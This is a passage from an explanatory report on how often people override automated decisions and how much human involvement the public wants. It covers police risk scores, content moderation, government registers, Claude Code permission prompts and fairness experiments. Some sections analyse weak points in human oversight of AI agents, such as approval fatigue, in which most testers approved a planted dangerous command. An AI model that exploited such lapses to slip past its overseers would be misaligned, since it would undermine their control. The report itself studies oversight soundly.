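Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to rate the danger to women who report a violent partner. Officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) said that officers accept its scores about 95 percent of the time, although they are trained to overrule a score when the evidence calls for it. The officials did not say whether officers mostly raised or lowered the other 5 percent, which matters because a higher score brings the woman more protection.

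### Online posts

In principle, content moderation has the best public data of any sector. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that researchers welcomed the database because it grows continuously and anyone can analyse the raw entries. Platforms had previously published totals covering six months or more, which made individual decisions hard to study. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) confirms that every published entry names the platform and states whether the decision was automated. The database separately records whether software found the post.

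A platform can describe a decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Anyone can count these labels, but platforms use them differently. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of entries from large social media platforms, attributes this to the official guidance. The guidance defines "fully automated" to mean that no person took part at any point in the decision process, but it doesn't define where that process begins or ends.

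If a moderator judges a video once and software then removes 10,000 copies of it, the guidance allows a platform to report those removals as fully automated, since nobody looked at the copies, or as partially automated, since a person made the original judgement. The audit found an inconsistency of this size at Meta, which declared heavy use of fully automated decisions in its own transparency reports but none in its early submissions to the database, where it labelled most entries "partially automated". A total for the whole industry would depend heavily on which of Meta's descriptions it used.

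Even if every label were accurate, the database would be a poor source for override rates. "Partially automated" covers a moderator who studies each flagged post as well as one who clicks through hundreds an hour. Platforms also have to explain only the restrictions they impose, so the database has no entry when a moderator protects an author by leaving up a post that software proposed removing.

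### Government registers

The Ombudsman of New South Wales, Australia, commissioned university researchers to survey automated systems in the state's government. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reports that they wrote to 206 departments and agencies during 2023. Of the 77 that replied, 31 said they had no automated systems and 46 reported a total of 136. A third of those systems were still planned, in development or on trial.

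The most common technology was the structured decision-making tool, which guides an official through a decision. Respondents named it for 45 systems, compared with 24 that applied rules fully automatically. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that the systems more often support officials than replace them, and that public servants keep much of the authority. That is a fair description of the systems, but it may not hold for the decisions, because some systems make far more decisions than others. An agency might have one system that sends a million penalty notices a year by itself and another that helps officials with 500 licence applications. Officials would then make the decisions in half of the agency's systems, but only 0.05 percent of its decisions overall.

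The researchers call the work "a mapping, not a counting". Respondents specified the technology for only 99 of the 136 systems, and the mix varied between parts of government. Fully automatic rules made up 55 percent of the systems in the regional portfolio, while structured tools made up 67 percent in customer service. The survey did not cover hospitals' clinical systems. The total also depends on who counted the systems and when. *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute, reports 275 systems on the Ombudsman's published list. The researchers had found 136 in state bodies and 77 in local councils, and their analysis left out systems that agencies reported to the Ombudsman later.

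Britain and the United States also publish such registers. British public bodies fill in transparency records that describe each tool and how staff review its output, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. A citizen can learn from these registers that an official checks the output, but usually not how often the official changes it.

### Credit, prescriptions and insurance claims

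Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a low-side override, a loan officer approves someone who scored below the cut-off, and in a high-side override, the officer refuses someone who scored above it. A single override rate combines the two, so if the officer at the fictional bank changes ten decisions, the rate is the same whether those are ten extra approvals or ten extra refusals.

Banks have good reason to track how often their staff override lending software, but little reason to publish the figures. US mortgage lenders report to federal regulators both what their automated underwriting software recommended and what they decided. To protect applicants' privacy, the regulators publish the decisions without the recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell which mortgages were approved against the software's advice.

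Overrides are far more common in hospitals, but the word means something different there. A doctor orders a drug, the software warns of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor overrides the warning by keeping the order. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. The figures are old and vary widely, so they are a poor guide to any hospital's rate today. They still show how much the order of events matters, because the doctor decides before the warning appears and dismissing it leaves that decision in place.

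The best-known figure for insurance claims comes from the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), which used the US health insurer's internal documents. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account. The average covers only refusals, so it can't show how often the doctors overrode the software, but it does limit how much checking the refused claims can have received.

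### AI agents

The most detailed recent figures concern AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, editing files and using other software. The company that supplies the agent can log each approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Its users review work on their own projects, so they suffer from a bad approval themselves, while a loan officer or job-centre clerk mostly does not.

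Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. It concedes that most commands are probably safe and routine, in which case users are right to approve nearly all of them.

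The agent takes many actions without asking the user. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users have at some point chosen that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. If every session had the same number of actions, and the other three quarters of sessions asked about every one, a 3 percent rejection rate for requests would mean that users reject about 2 percent of all actions (0.75 × 0.03). The true share is probably lower, because nearly half of active command-line users have also written rules that approve certain commands in advance.

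As people gain experience with an AI agent, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop, in the terms used earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users.

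Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and some surely are, but users also interrupt without finding anything wrong with a decision, for example because the agent is slow. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to carry on alone.

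The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. The user then decides, but among options the agent has drawn up, much as the loan officer does at level 3 of the ten-level scale.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic can see only individual actions by agents that its customers have built. It estimates that 73 percent of these actions have a human in the loop "in some way". This is a loose standard, and Anthropic's own model, which classified the actions, may have missed reviews that happen later in a customer's process. Humans were involved in 67 percent of actions in highly complex tasks, compared with 87 percent in the simplest tasks. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

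### What makes people step in

Clerks, developers and doctors all most often make the choice that lets their work continue. A clerk who accepts a profile can call the next person in the queue, a developer who approves a command gets the program finished sooner, and a doctor who dismisses an alert can complete the prescription. This probably explains why doctors overrule software so often and clerks so seldom better than any difference in their attitude to machines. Designers decide which choice is easy, so they strongly influence the override rate before anyone reviews a case.

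Error rates also affect how often people intervene, since better software leaves them less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop is consistent with staff having fewer errors to correct, but they may also have grown used to the tool or become less watchful.

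The evidence on workload is better. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who approve things repeatedly stop paying close attention. But people who click quickly also get through more requests, which could explain part of the drop. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

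The gap between commands and plans suggests that people also respond to the stakes and to how easily they can judge a proposal. They reject 3 percent of commands and 39 percent of plans in the same product, so a general reluctance to disagree with software can't be the whole explanation. A plan sets the direction for everything that follows, and a developer can assess it without knowing the details of each command. It also arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy. But plans may simply be wrong more often, or leave more room for taste.

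High stakes don't reliably produce more overrides, though. VioGén scores concern the risk of serious violence, yet police accept 19 in 20. An officer who lowers a score takes personal responsibility if an attack follows, and can no longer point to the system. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on such tools, told The Star that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, likewise argues that automation bias and institutional caution lead officials to set aside their own judgement. The study draws on legal sources, technical assessments and official documents, so it offers an explanation for the low override rates but doesn't measure them.

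How far frontline staff oversee an algorithm can depend partly on their employer. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish job centres, identifies policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology as influences, and argues that earlier research paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking. This fits the variation AlgorithmWatch describes among offices using the same software. In many areas the computer's result was final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis.

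A reviewer's standing probably matters too. The judge in Dane County departed from about a quarter of the recommendations, while Polish clerks departed from fewer than 1 in 100. No supervisor reprimands judges for ignoring a score. The judge also had information that the score left out. But bail recommendations and job-centre profiles differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of standing.

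Gemma Galdón, who runs an algorithm-auditing firm, told Pascual that leaving the choice entirely to the reviewer is a problem because, without very clear instructions, some users will always trust the software more and validate its verdict. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an adviser on the ethics of algorithms, added that people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and reject it when it contradicts their prejudices. If so, two offices could have the same override rate even though staff in one are correcting errors and staff in the other are acting on prejudice.

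Requiring staff to give reasons for overriding a machine should reduce overrides, because it adds work only to overriding. None of the figures in the table tests this. An employer could test it by requiring written reasons for overrides in a random half of cases, and could also sometimes ask for reasons when staff accept an output. If overrides became more common when staff also had to explain accepting, some of the earlier agreement was probably a way of avoiding paperwork.

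### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The numbers in the table cover acts too different to show that doctors are the most independent and Polish clerks the least. A doctor who dismisses an alert gives the patient the drug the doctor had already chosen. A clerk who moves someone from the third profile to the second lets that person apply for training and other help that would otherwise be unavailable to them. One such change may matter more than a thousand dismissed alerts about a combination of drugs that a patient has taken safely for years.

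The unit of counting also has a large effect. Suppose a developer rejects each permission request with a probability of 3 percent, independently of the others, and a session contains 50 requests. The chance of at least one rejection in the session is:

**1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78**

The same behaviour could be reported as intervention in 3 percent of requests or in 78 percent of sessions. The Polish figure of 1 percent can only be counted one way, because a job-centre clerk makes one decision per person. Comparing it with either developer figure would be arbitrary.

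Comparing one system with itself over time is safer if the same kinds of cases still reach a person, but in Claude Code they no longer do. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. The old system of requests returns only after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

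In a hypothetical example, people might once have been asked to approve all 1,000 commands and rejected 30. Under the new default, they might be asked about only 20 doubtful ones and reject 8. The override rate would rise from 3 to 40 percent, although people would be stopping far fewer commands.

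## How much human involvement do people say they want?

Most people say they would give software a share of a decision as long as a person keeps the larger share. In *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (2021), Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues varied the stated weight of humans and machines in management decisions and measured how acceptable people found each split. Acceptance rose until the human share reached about 70 percent, then levelled off.

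On average, people found a 70/30 split in the human's favour about as acceptable as leaving the machine out altogether. If they had objected to machines on principle, they would have kept preferring more human control all the way to 100 percent. The average may level off because nearly everyone stops caring once people have a clear majority of the control, or because some want no machine at all, others want more of it, and the two groups cancel out. In the first case, an employer could expect much the same reaction to any split above 70 percent, but in the second, every split would disappoint somebody.

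These weights cannot be compared with override rates like those of the Polish job centres, because a manager with 70 percent of the say could still agree with the software in every case and have an override rate of zero.

### What 70 percent of the say would mean

Unlike most surveys, *Trust and AI weight* (2025) used a calculation to show respondents what a percentage of a decision means. Business students in south China imagined being managers who shared decisions with an AI colleague. In the hiring version, the manager and the AI each score the applicants, and the final score is a weighted average. In the worked example, the manager gives applicant A 80 points and applicant B 90, while the AI gives A 90 and B 80. With equal weights, both applicants get a final score of 85.

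If the manager has 70 percent of the weight instead, the scores are:

**A: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83**

**B: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87**

The manager's favourite gets the job, as would happen with any manager's weight above 50 percent, so the AI's 30 percent doesn't change the result. But if the AI scores A at 100 and B at 60, A gets 86 and B gets 81, and the AI's favourite wins despite the manager's larger weight. The manager would need more than 80 percent for their own favourite to win. Someone whose scores are close together can therefore lose to an AI with less weight whose scores are further apart, and few survey respondents are likely to think of that when they choose a percentage.

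In a yes-or-no decision, a loan officer with 70 percent of the vote wins every disagreement with software that has the other 30 percent. The result would be the same if the officer had 51 percent or 99 percent.

The students gave AI more weight than the 30 percent that Haesevoets and colleagues' results suggest. They chose 42 percent on average for hiring (111 students) and 49 percent for performance reviews that affect pay (210 students). The country, the tasks or four more years of AI progress could explain the difference. So could the worked example, which showed the students a figure of 50 percent before they answered on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers asked what weight the students would "expect" AI to have, and people can expect more automation than they would like.

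Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points in the second study. In both studies, students who worked as managers gave AI slightly more weight than those who did not. Students who trusted AI more also gave it more weight, with correlations of about 0.55. The researchers measured both in one sitting, so this doesn't show that building trust would change the split students want.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed a far larger group, more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The survey was run from the University of Melbourne with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. Respondents with jobs chose the most acceptable of five ways to divide management decisions between people and AI, covering hiring, promotions, pay rises and the allocation of work.

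| Human share | AI share | Employees who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 25% | 75% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 2% |

The average choice was a human share of about 65 percent, close to the 70 percent in the earlier study, although 70 percent was not an option here. Only one employee in seven wanted no AI involvement, and hardly any wanted no human involvement. These answers are useful because employees are the decision subjects when a manager sets their pay or turns down a promotion. However, Gillespie and colleagues asked about all these decisions together, so an employee who would let software draw up the rota but not choose whom to promote had to give one answer for both.

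### Human override among other safeguards

In the same survey, 84 percent of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people could intervene to correct, override or challenge its output. Read alongside the survey's other answers, this figure is much weaker evidence that the public wants human override than it appears on its own.

| Safeguard | Would be more willing to trust the system |
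|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| The organisation monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The organisation trains employees in safe use | 84% |
| People can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system follows international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
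| An independent third party vouches for the system | 74% |

Human override scored no higher than staff training. All but one of the safeguards scored between 82 and 86 percent, so respondents mostly said they wanted safeguards in general. They did make some distinctions, since outside assurance scored 8 points below the next lowest. But nothing in the answers suggests that they would miss human override more than the other safeguards, or accept it as a substitute for accuracy checks.

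The wording also combines different powers, such as a loan officer's power to override a score before the letter goes out and an applicant's power to challenge a refusal afterwards. Respondents may want one of these powers and have little interest in the other. Someone who deeply distrusts AI systems can also truthfully say they would be "more willing to trust" them even if they would still distrust them, and 54 percent of respondents were wary of trusting AI systems.

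Gillespie and colleagues also modelled which attitudes best predict trust in AI. The strongest predictor combined confidence in the organisations that use AI with a belief that current laws make it safe. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. This fits the idea that people judge a system partly by who runs it. But believing that companies and governments will use AI well is already close to trusting AI, so some of the strong relationship may come from measuring nearly the same attitude twice. The model does not include human override, so it can't show how much that would add.

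### What workers want to keep

People who use AI in their own jobs may have different reasons for wanting to keep a task, such as enjoying it, needing the income or expecting the blame for mistakes. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. They created the five-level Human Agency Scale to record the answers. The last column applies each level to the fictional bank.

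| Level | Role of the person | A loan application |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None; the AI does the task alone | Software assesses the application from start to finish |
| H2 | Minimal input | An officer occasionally supplies a missing document |
| H3 | Equal partner, with better results than either could get alone | An officer and the software each assess the application and compare results |
| H4 | Input that the AI needs to complete the task | Software prepares the file but needs the officer's assessment to finish |
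| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the AI cannot function | An officer directs every step |

The middle level, H3, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. The result for editors is tentative, because 1,500 workers across 104 occupations is only about 14 per occupation. The pattern across all occupations is more reliable, as is the finding that H5 tasks tended to involve a lot of communication with other people.

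Workers rated how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", although Shao and colleagues describe the results as the levels workers desire. A worker who wants to hand over a tedious report but expects the AI to get it wrong should answer that a lot of collaboration is needed. Shao and colleagues also asked how much workers would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely. For 46 percent of tasks, the average answer was above the midpoint of the scale, even after workers had considered their enjoyment of the task and the risk to their jobs. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

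Some of the demand for partnership therefore probably reflects doubts about the software. Among the 28 percent of workers who voiced worries or negative feelings about AI, the most common concerns were that it was inaccurate or unreliable (45 percent) and that it would take their jobs (23 percent). If AI becomes more reliable, workers who chose H3 because they considered it unreliable could move to H2 or H1 without any change in what they value. The answers date from the first half of 2025, so they are already old as a judgement of what AI can do.

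Other workers wanted to stay involved partly because they valued doing the work themselves, which better software would not change. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about automating only 17 percent of tasks, and several objected to AI creating content but welcomed its help with routine work.

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI specialists rate the tasks on the same scale. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the specialists thought necessary, and for 26.9 percent they chose the same level. The specialists presumably knew more about the software and less about the job than the workers did. The researchers didn't ask either group about authority, though. An officer might think the software can assess an application alone (H1) and still want the right to veto the result.

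### A person or a machine

The studies so far offered people some mixture of human and machine. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked about humans and machines separately. They recruited 777 people in the United States through an online panel and gave each person one of four scenarios in which a company must judge a risk before making a decision. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for employees to make the judgement, and how acceptable for an automated system. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

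| Decision | Human | Automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 31.5 points |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% | 26.3 points |
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 12.8 points |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% | 1 point |

People strongly preferred human decisions for hiring and mortgages, and slightly preferred them for prison sentences. For insurance, there was no significant difference. Automation was about as acceptable there as in hiring and mortgages, but human decisions had less support. Across the four scenarios, approval of human decisions spanned 30 points, compared with only 15 for automated ones, so the preference for people depended more on who the human decision-makers were than on views of automation.

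In their explanations, participants valued employees who could look beyond the numbers, for example by recognising that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may lack a long credit history through no fault of their own. They also worried that employees might be prejudiced, in a bad mood or, in the insurance scenario, under pressure to meet quotas. Many praised automated systems for treating everyone alike, while others expected them to repeat past discrimination. An insurer that adds a human reviewer may therefore gain little approval if customers believe the reviewer has a quota to meet.

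Bosri and colleagues did not offer automation with a human reviewer as an option, so their results can't show how many of the people who rejected automation would have accepted that. Research on other uses of AI suggests that some would. A review of public attitudes by Biały and colleagues found that people tend to support AI more when it seems to extend human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, than when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten rights.

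### Wanting a person or wanting control

When people say they want human involvement, they may also mean that they want to stay in charge themselves. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) separated this wish from a preference for humans over algorithms. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features the researchers vary independently. In the first of three studies, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose either a human expert or an algorithm to handle it. Each adviser either made the investment automatically or left the final say to the participant, and promised an annual profit of either 3 or 21 percent. Each participant saw one of the 16 possible combinations.

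The 16 combinations gave the expert and the algorithm the same range of features, so if people disliked algorithms as such, they should have leaned towards the expert overall. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, slightly on the expert's side of the midpoint of 4, but chance could easily explain the difference. Schaap and colleagues found little evidence of a default aversion to algorithms across all three studies, which included 841 people and decisions about dating as well as money. People cared about keeping control and about getting good results, and how they weighed the two depended on the context.

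The gap between the promised profits was unrealistically large, which made it easy to care about results. Participants without control also read that the money would leave their bank account automatically, which many people would resist no matter who was responsible. Even so, the experiment exposes an ambiguity in the other studies, because someone who asks for "human control" in a survey may be imagining that they would have that control themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf) likewise found that people kept decisions for themselves whether the alternative was an AI agent or another person.

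A loan officer's review puts a person in charge of the decision, but that person works for the bank. The applicant gains no control, apart from any right to appeal or to correct the file. People who want the final say over their own investments may therefore not be satisfied when a bank employee has the final say over their loan.

### Answers without a price

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf put real rewards at stake, but most of the other answers concern imagined decisions. No one in Bosri and colleagues' study stood to lose a mortgage, and the researchers acknowledge that imagined cases may lack the emotional weight of real ones. They also warn that people may give the answers they think sound respectable. For example, someone who suspects that a machine would set fairer prison sentences may not say so for fear of sounding callous.

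The surveys also attached no cost or delay to human involvement. If the fictional bank's officer reviewed all 1,000 applications a month instead of 200, the work would take 50 hours rather than ten, and customers would have to pay more in fees or interest, or wait longer. A respondent who wants people to have 75 percent of the say might accept less if 75 percent meant waiting two weeks for a loan.

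Preferences can look different when people have to give something up to satisfy them. Bosri and colleagues made some of their participants choose between an accurate system and an unbiased one. Participants had written at length about the importance of fairness, yet in the mortgage scenario 75 percent chose a more accurate system that moderately or strongly favoured one group of people. The favoured group was brunettes, which probably made the bias easier to tolerate than racial bias would have been. None of the surveys required people to give up accuracy, time or money to have a human reviewer, although Schaap and colleagues did make participants weigh profit against control in their experiment.

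The survey also made it easy to agree. Gillespie and colleagues presented each safeguard as a statement to agree or disagree with, and counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. It is hard to see why anyone would trust a system less because its staff had training. A better test would ask people to choose between safeguards, such as human override and independent accuracy checks, or would include a useless safeguard to see how many people endorsed it too.

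People also do not always behave as their answers suggest. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, most employees wanted humans to keep the larger share of management decisions, yet 66 percent of those who use AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) observes that research on workers' preferences mainly covers what they want AI to do. Once an employer has installed a system, rules about authority and accountability limit what workers can do, whatever they prefer.

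Even when people make a real choice, their preference can be unclear. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment in which 64 percent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide their pay for a set of tasks, but participants were generally happier with the decisions that people made.

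## Does adding a human raise the confidence of the people being judged?

Telling people that a human takes part in an automated decision sometimes makes the decision seem fairer. Four experiments have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a decision process and comparing their ratings. In two, people rated a machine and a person together as fairer than a machine alone. In the other two, adding a person made no detectable difference.

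Much of the related research tests whether people prefer a human decision to a machine's, which is a different question. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about imagined decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. A randomly chosen group read about decisions with human involvement, and the rest read about decisions supported by AI. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except in financial investment. The gap was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities.

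A hospital could learn from this experiment that it may lose some trust if it brings in AI. But the experiment seems to compare human decisions with AI-supported ones, so it can't show whether a doctor's review would restore that trust.

### Four degrees of involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach ran the largest of the four experiments (*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, 2022). They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person three scenarios. In one, the police predict where violent assaults will happen so that they can search everyone in a small area for weapons. In another, a school admissions board estimates whether applicants will graduate. In the third, an immigration officer estimates a refugee's chance of finding work in a particular place.

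Each participant read about the same degree of human involvement in all three scenarios. In the high-involvement version, the decision would "never be based on the computer algorithm alone", because the official would also analyse every case. In the low-involvement version, the decision would "usually" be based on the algorithm alone, and the official would analyse only some cases. The official had the final say in both of these versions. In the machine-only version, the official collected the information but could not override the result.

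Participants did not learn how any case turned out. They rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), with these average results:

| Version | Who analyses the case | All scenarios | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | The algorithm and always the official | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human alone | The official | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
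| Low involvement | The algorithm and sometimes the official | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Machine alone | The algorithm | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

The official who also used an algorithm scored higher than the human alone, so participants did not simply want as much human control as possible. The human alone and the official who usually relied on the algorithm differed by 0.05 points, which chance could easily explain. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, a public agency that moves from human decisions to software with occasional human analysis might therefore lose little perceived fairness, while one that removes the official entirely would lose more.

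All these differences are small. The largest gap, between high involvement and the machine alone, is 0.56 points. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach put the standard deviation of the ratings at about 1.55 points, so that gap is about 0.36 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each of those groups, the one who had read about high involvement would give the higher rating roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten if there were no effect. Every average was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find even the machine alone more fair than unfair.

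Low human involvement scored only 0.20 points, or 0.13 standard deviations, higher than the machine alone. The difference was statistically significant across the three scenarios combined, but not for police searches or refugee placement separately. A regression that accounted for each person answering three times, and for age, education and politics, produced the same ranking of the four versions.

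The police scenario shows that people's confidence in a human depends on who the human is. Participants rated a police officer deciding alone no higher than an algorithm alone, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest may reflect a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses of authority. They also cite Miller and Keiser's (2021) experiment on traffic enforcement, in which Black participants preferred automated cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested few Black people worked in the local force. Even so, an officer who analysed every case with an algorithm's help scored half a point higher than either the officer or the algorithm alone, perhaps because participants saw each as a check on the other.

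### Fairness and expected accuracy

People might rate human involvement as fairer because they expect it to produce fewer mistakes. So Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked how accurate the predictions would be, again on a scale from 1 to 7. High human involvement scored 5.20, low involvement 5.01, the human alone 4.90 and the machine alone 4.83. The last two did not differ significantly.

Expected accuracy explains much of the advantage in perceived fairness that high human involvement had over a human alone. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared participants who gave similar accuracy ratings, that advantage shrank and was only marginally significant. But the machine's disadvantage stayed about the same size. Participants expected the machine to be roughly as accurate as a human official and still considered it less fair.

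Evidence that an algorithm makes few errors might do little to win people over if they object to having no person involved. The statistical analysis can't prove that this is their objection, however, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach randomly assigned the degree of human involvement but not participants' beliefs about accuracy. They also asked about fairness before accuracy. Participants who had just called a procedure fair may have called it accurate to be consistent, which would make accuracy look more important than it was.

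### Two experiments that found no effect

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested human oversight alongside other safeguards. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer who applies to a bank for a loan and gets a refusal a few hours later. Participants saw one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in four respects:

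- whether a bank employee oversaw decisions in which the algorithm had low confidence
- whether Kim received an explanation, including what would have led to an approval
- whether Kim could contest the refusal, and how
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

Participants then rated the procedure on seven questions about things like consistency, bias and the chance to be heard. The employee's oversight had no detectable effect on their average rating (p = 0.95), whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. A right to contest the refusal had a strong effect on the same ratings, accounting for about 14 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Explanations had a similarly strong effect on how fairly participants thought the bank had informed Kim. So participants were reading the story closely enough to respond to some of its details.

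Human oversight may have raised some parts of the rating and lowered others. In an exploratory analysis, participants who read about human oversight considered the process slightly less consistent and slightly less free of bias. Written comments were also divided. Of the 267 participants, 75 asked for more human involvement, including people whose version already had some, and 39 said that an algorithm would help to remove human bias. Another 47 pointed out that a process without people could be faster. If a bank adds an employee to the process, it could please some customers and worry others, leaving the average rating unchanged.

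Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also found no effect, this time among people who believed the decision was about them. They told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Workers entered their ID number, supposedly so the algorithm could assess their past work, and learned whether they had passed. In fact, Wang and colleagues assigned the results at random, and told participants so afterwards.

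Half of the workers read that the algorithm made the final decision, while the rest read that staff would consider its decision "on a case-by-case basis". Among the 579 workers in the analysis, staff involvement raised fairness ratings by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.11, so the true effect could well be zero. The result workers received mattered far more. Those who failed rated the process 1.04 points lower than those who passed. Evidence that the algorithm made more errors for some demographic groups lowered ratings by 0.40 points.

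### Civil servants and holiday rentals

Two years after the loan experiment, a team with several of the same members got a very different result in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025). They studied the detection of illegal holiday rentals, based on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not used. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists. Many of these hosts thought AI would be good at sorting through reports, but eight saw civil servants as a way to catch its errors. Hosts also expected a person to listen to their side, and one wanted to talk to "someone that can understand what I'm afraid of".

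The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people. Some read that an AI system evaluated a reported property and that a warning letter went out based on its result. Others read that the AI only screened properties, and that a civil servant evaluated its output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the warning. The versions also differed in the type of model and in whether the data came from public records or cameras.

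On a seven-point scale, participants rated the process with the civil servant 1.25 points fairer, more than twice the largest difference in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. They also rated the municipality as more able, more benevolent and more honest in its principles. But average benevolence ratings were still negative in both groups, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people judge public authorities harshly because they can't go elsewhere, and that some participants may have found a warning letter too severe whoever sent it.

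A further analysis suggested that the civil servant made the process seem fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able and more principled. Analysed alone, each impression accounted for nearly all of the difference in perceived fairness, so the two are unlikely to be separate causes. Participants more likely formed one general impression of the decision-maker, which influenced all their answers.

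### Analysing the case or supervising the machine

The table shows the human's role in each experiment and its effect on fairness ratings. All the experiments used seven-point scales, but the questions differed.

| Experiment | What the person does | Difference from the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Always analyses the case, then decides | +0.56 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low involvement | Sometimes analyses the case, usually relies on the algorithm | +0.20 |
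| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | Evaluates the AI's output, then decides | +1.25 |
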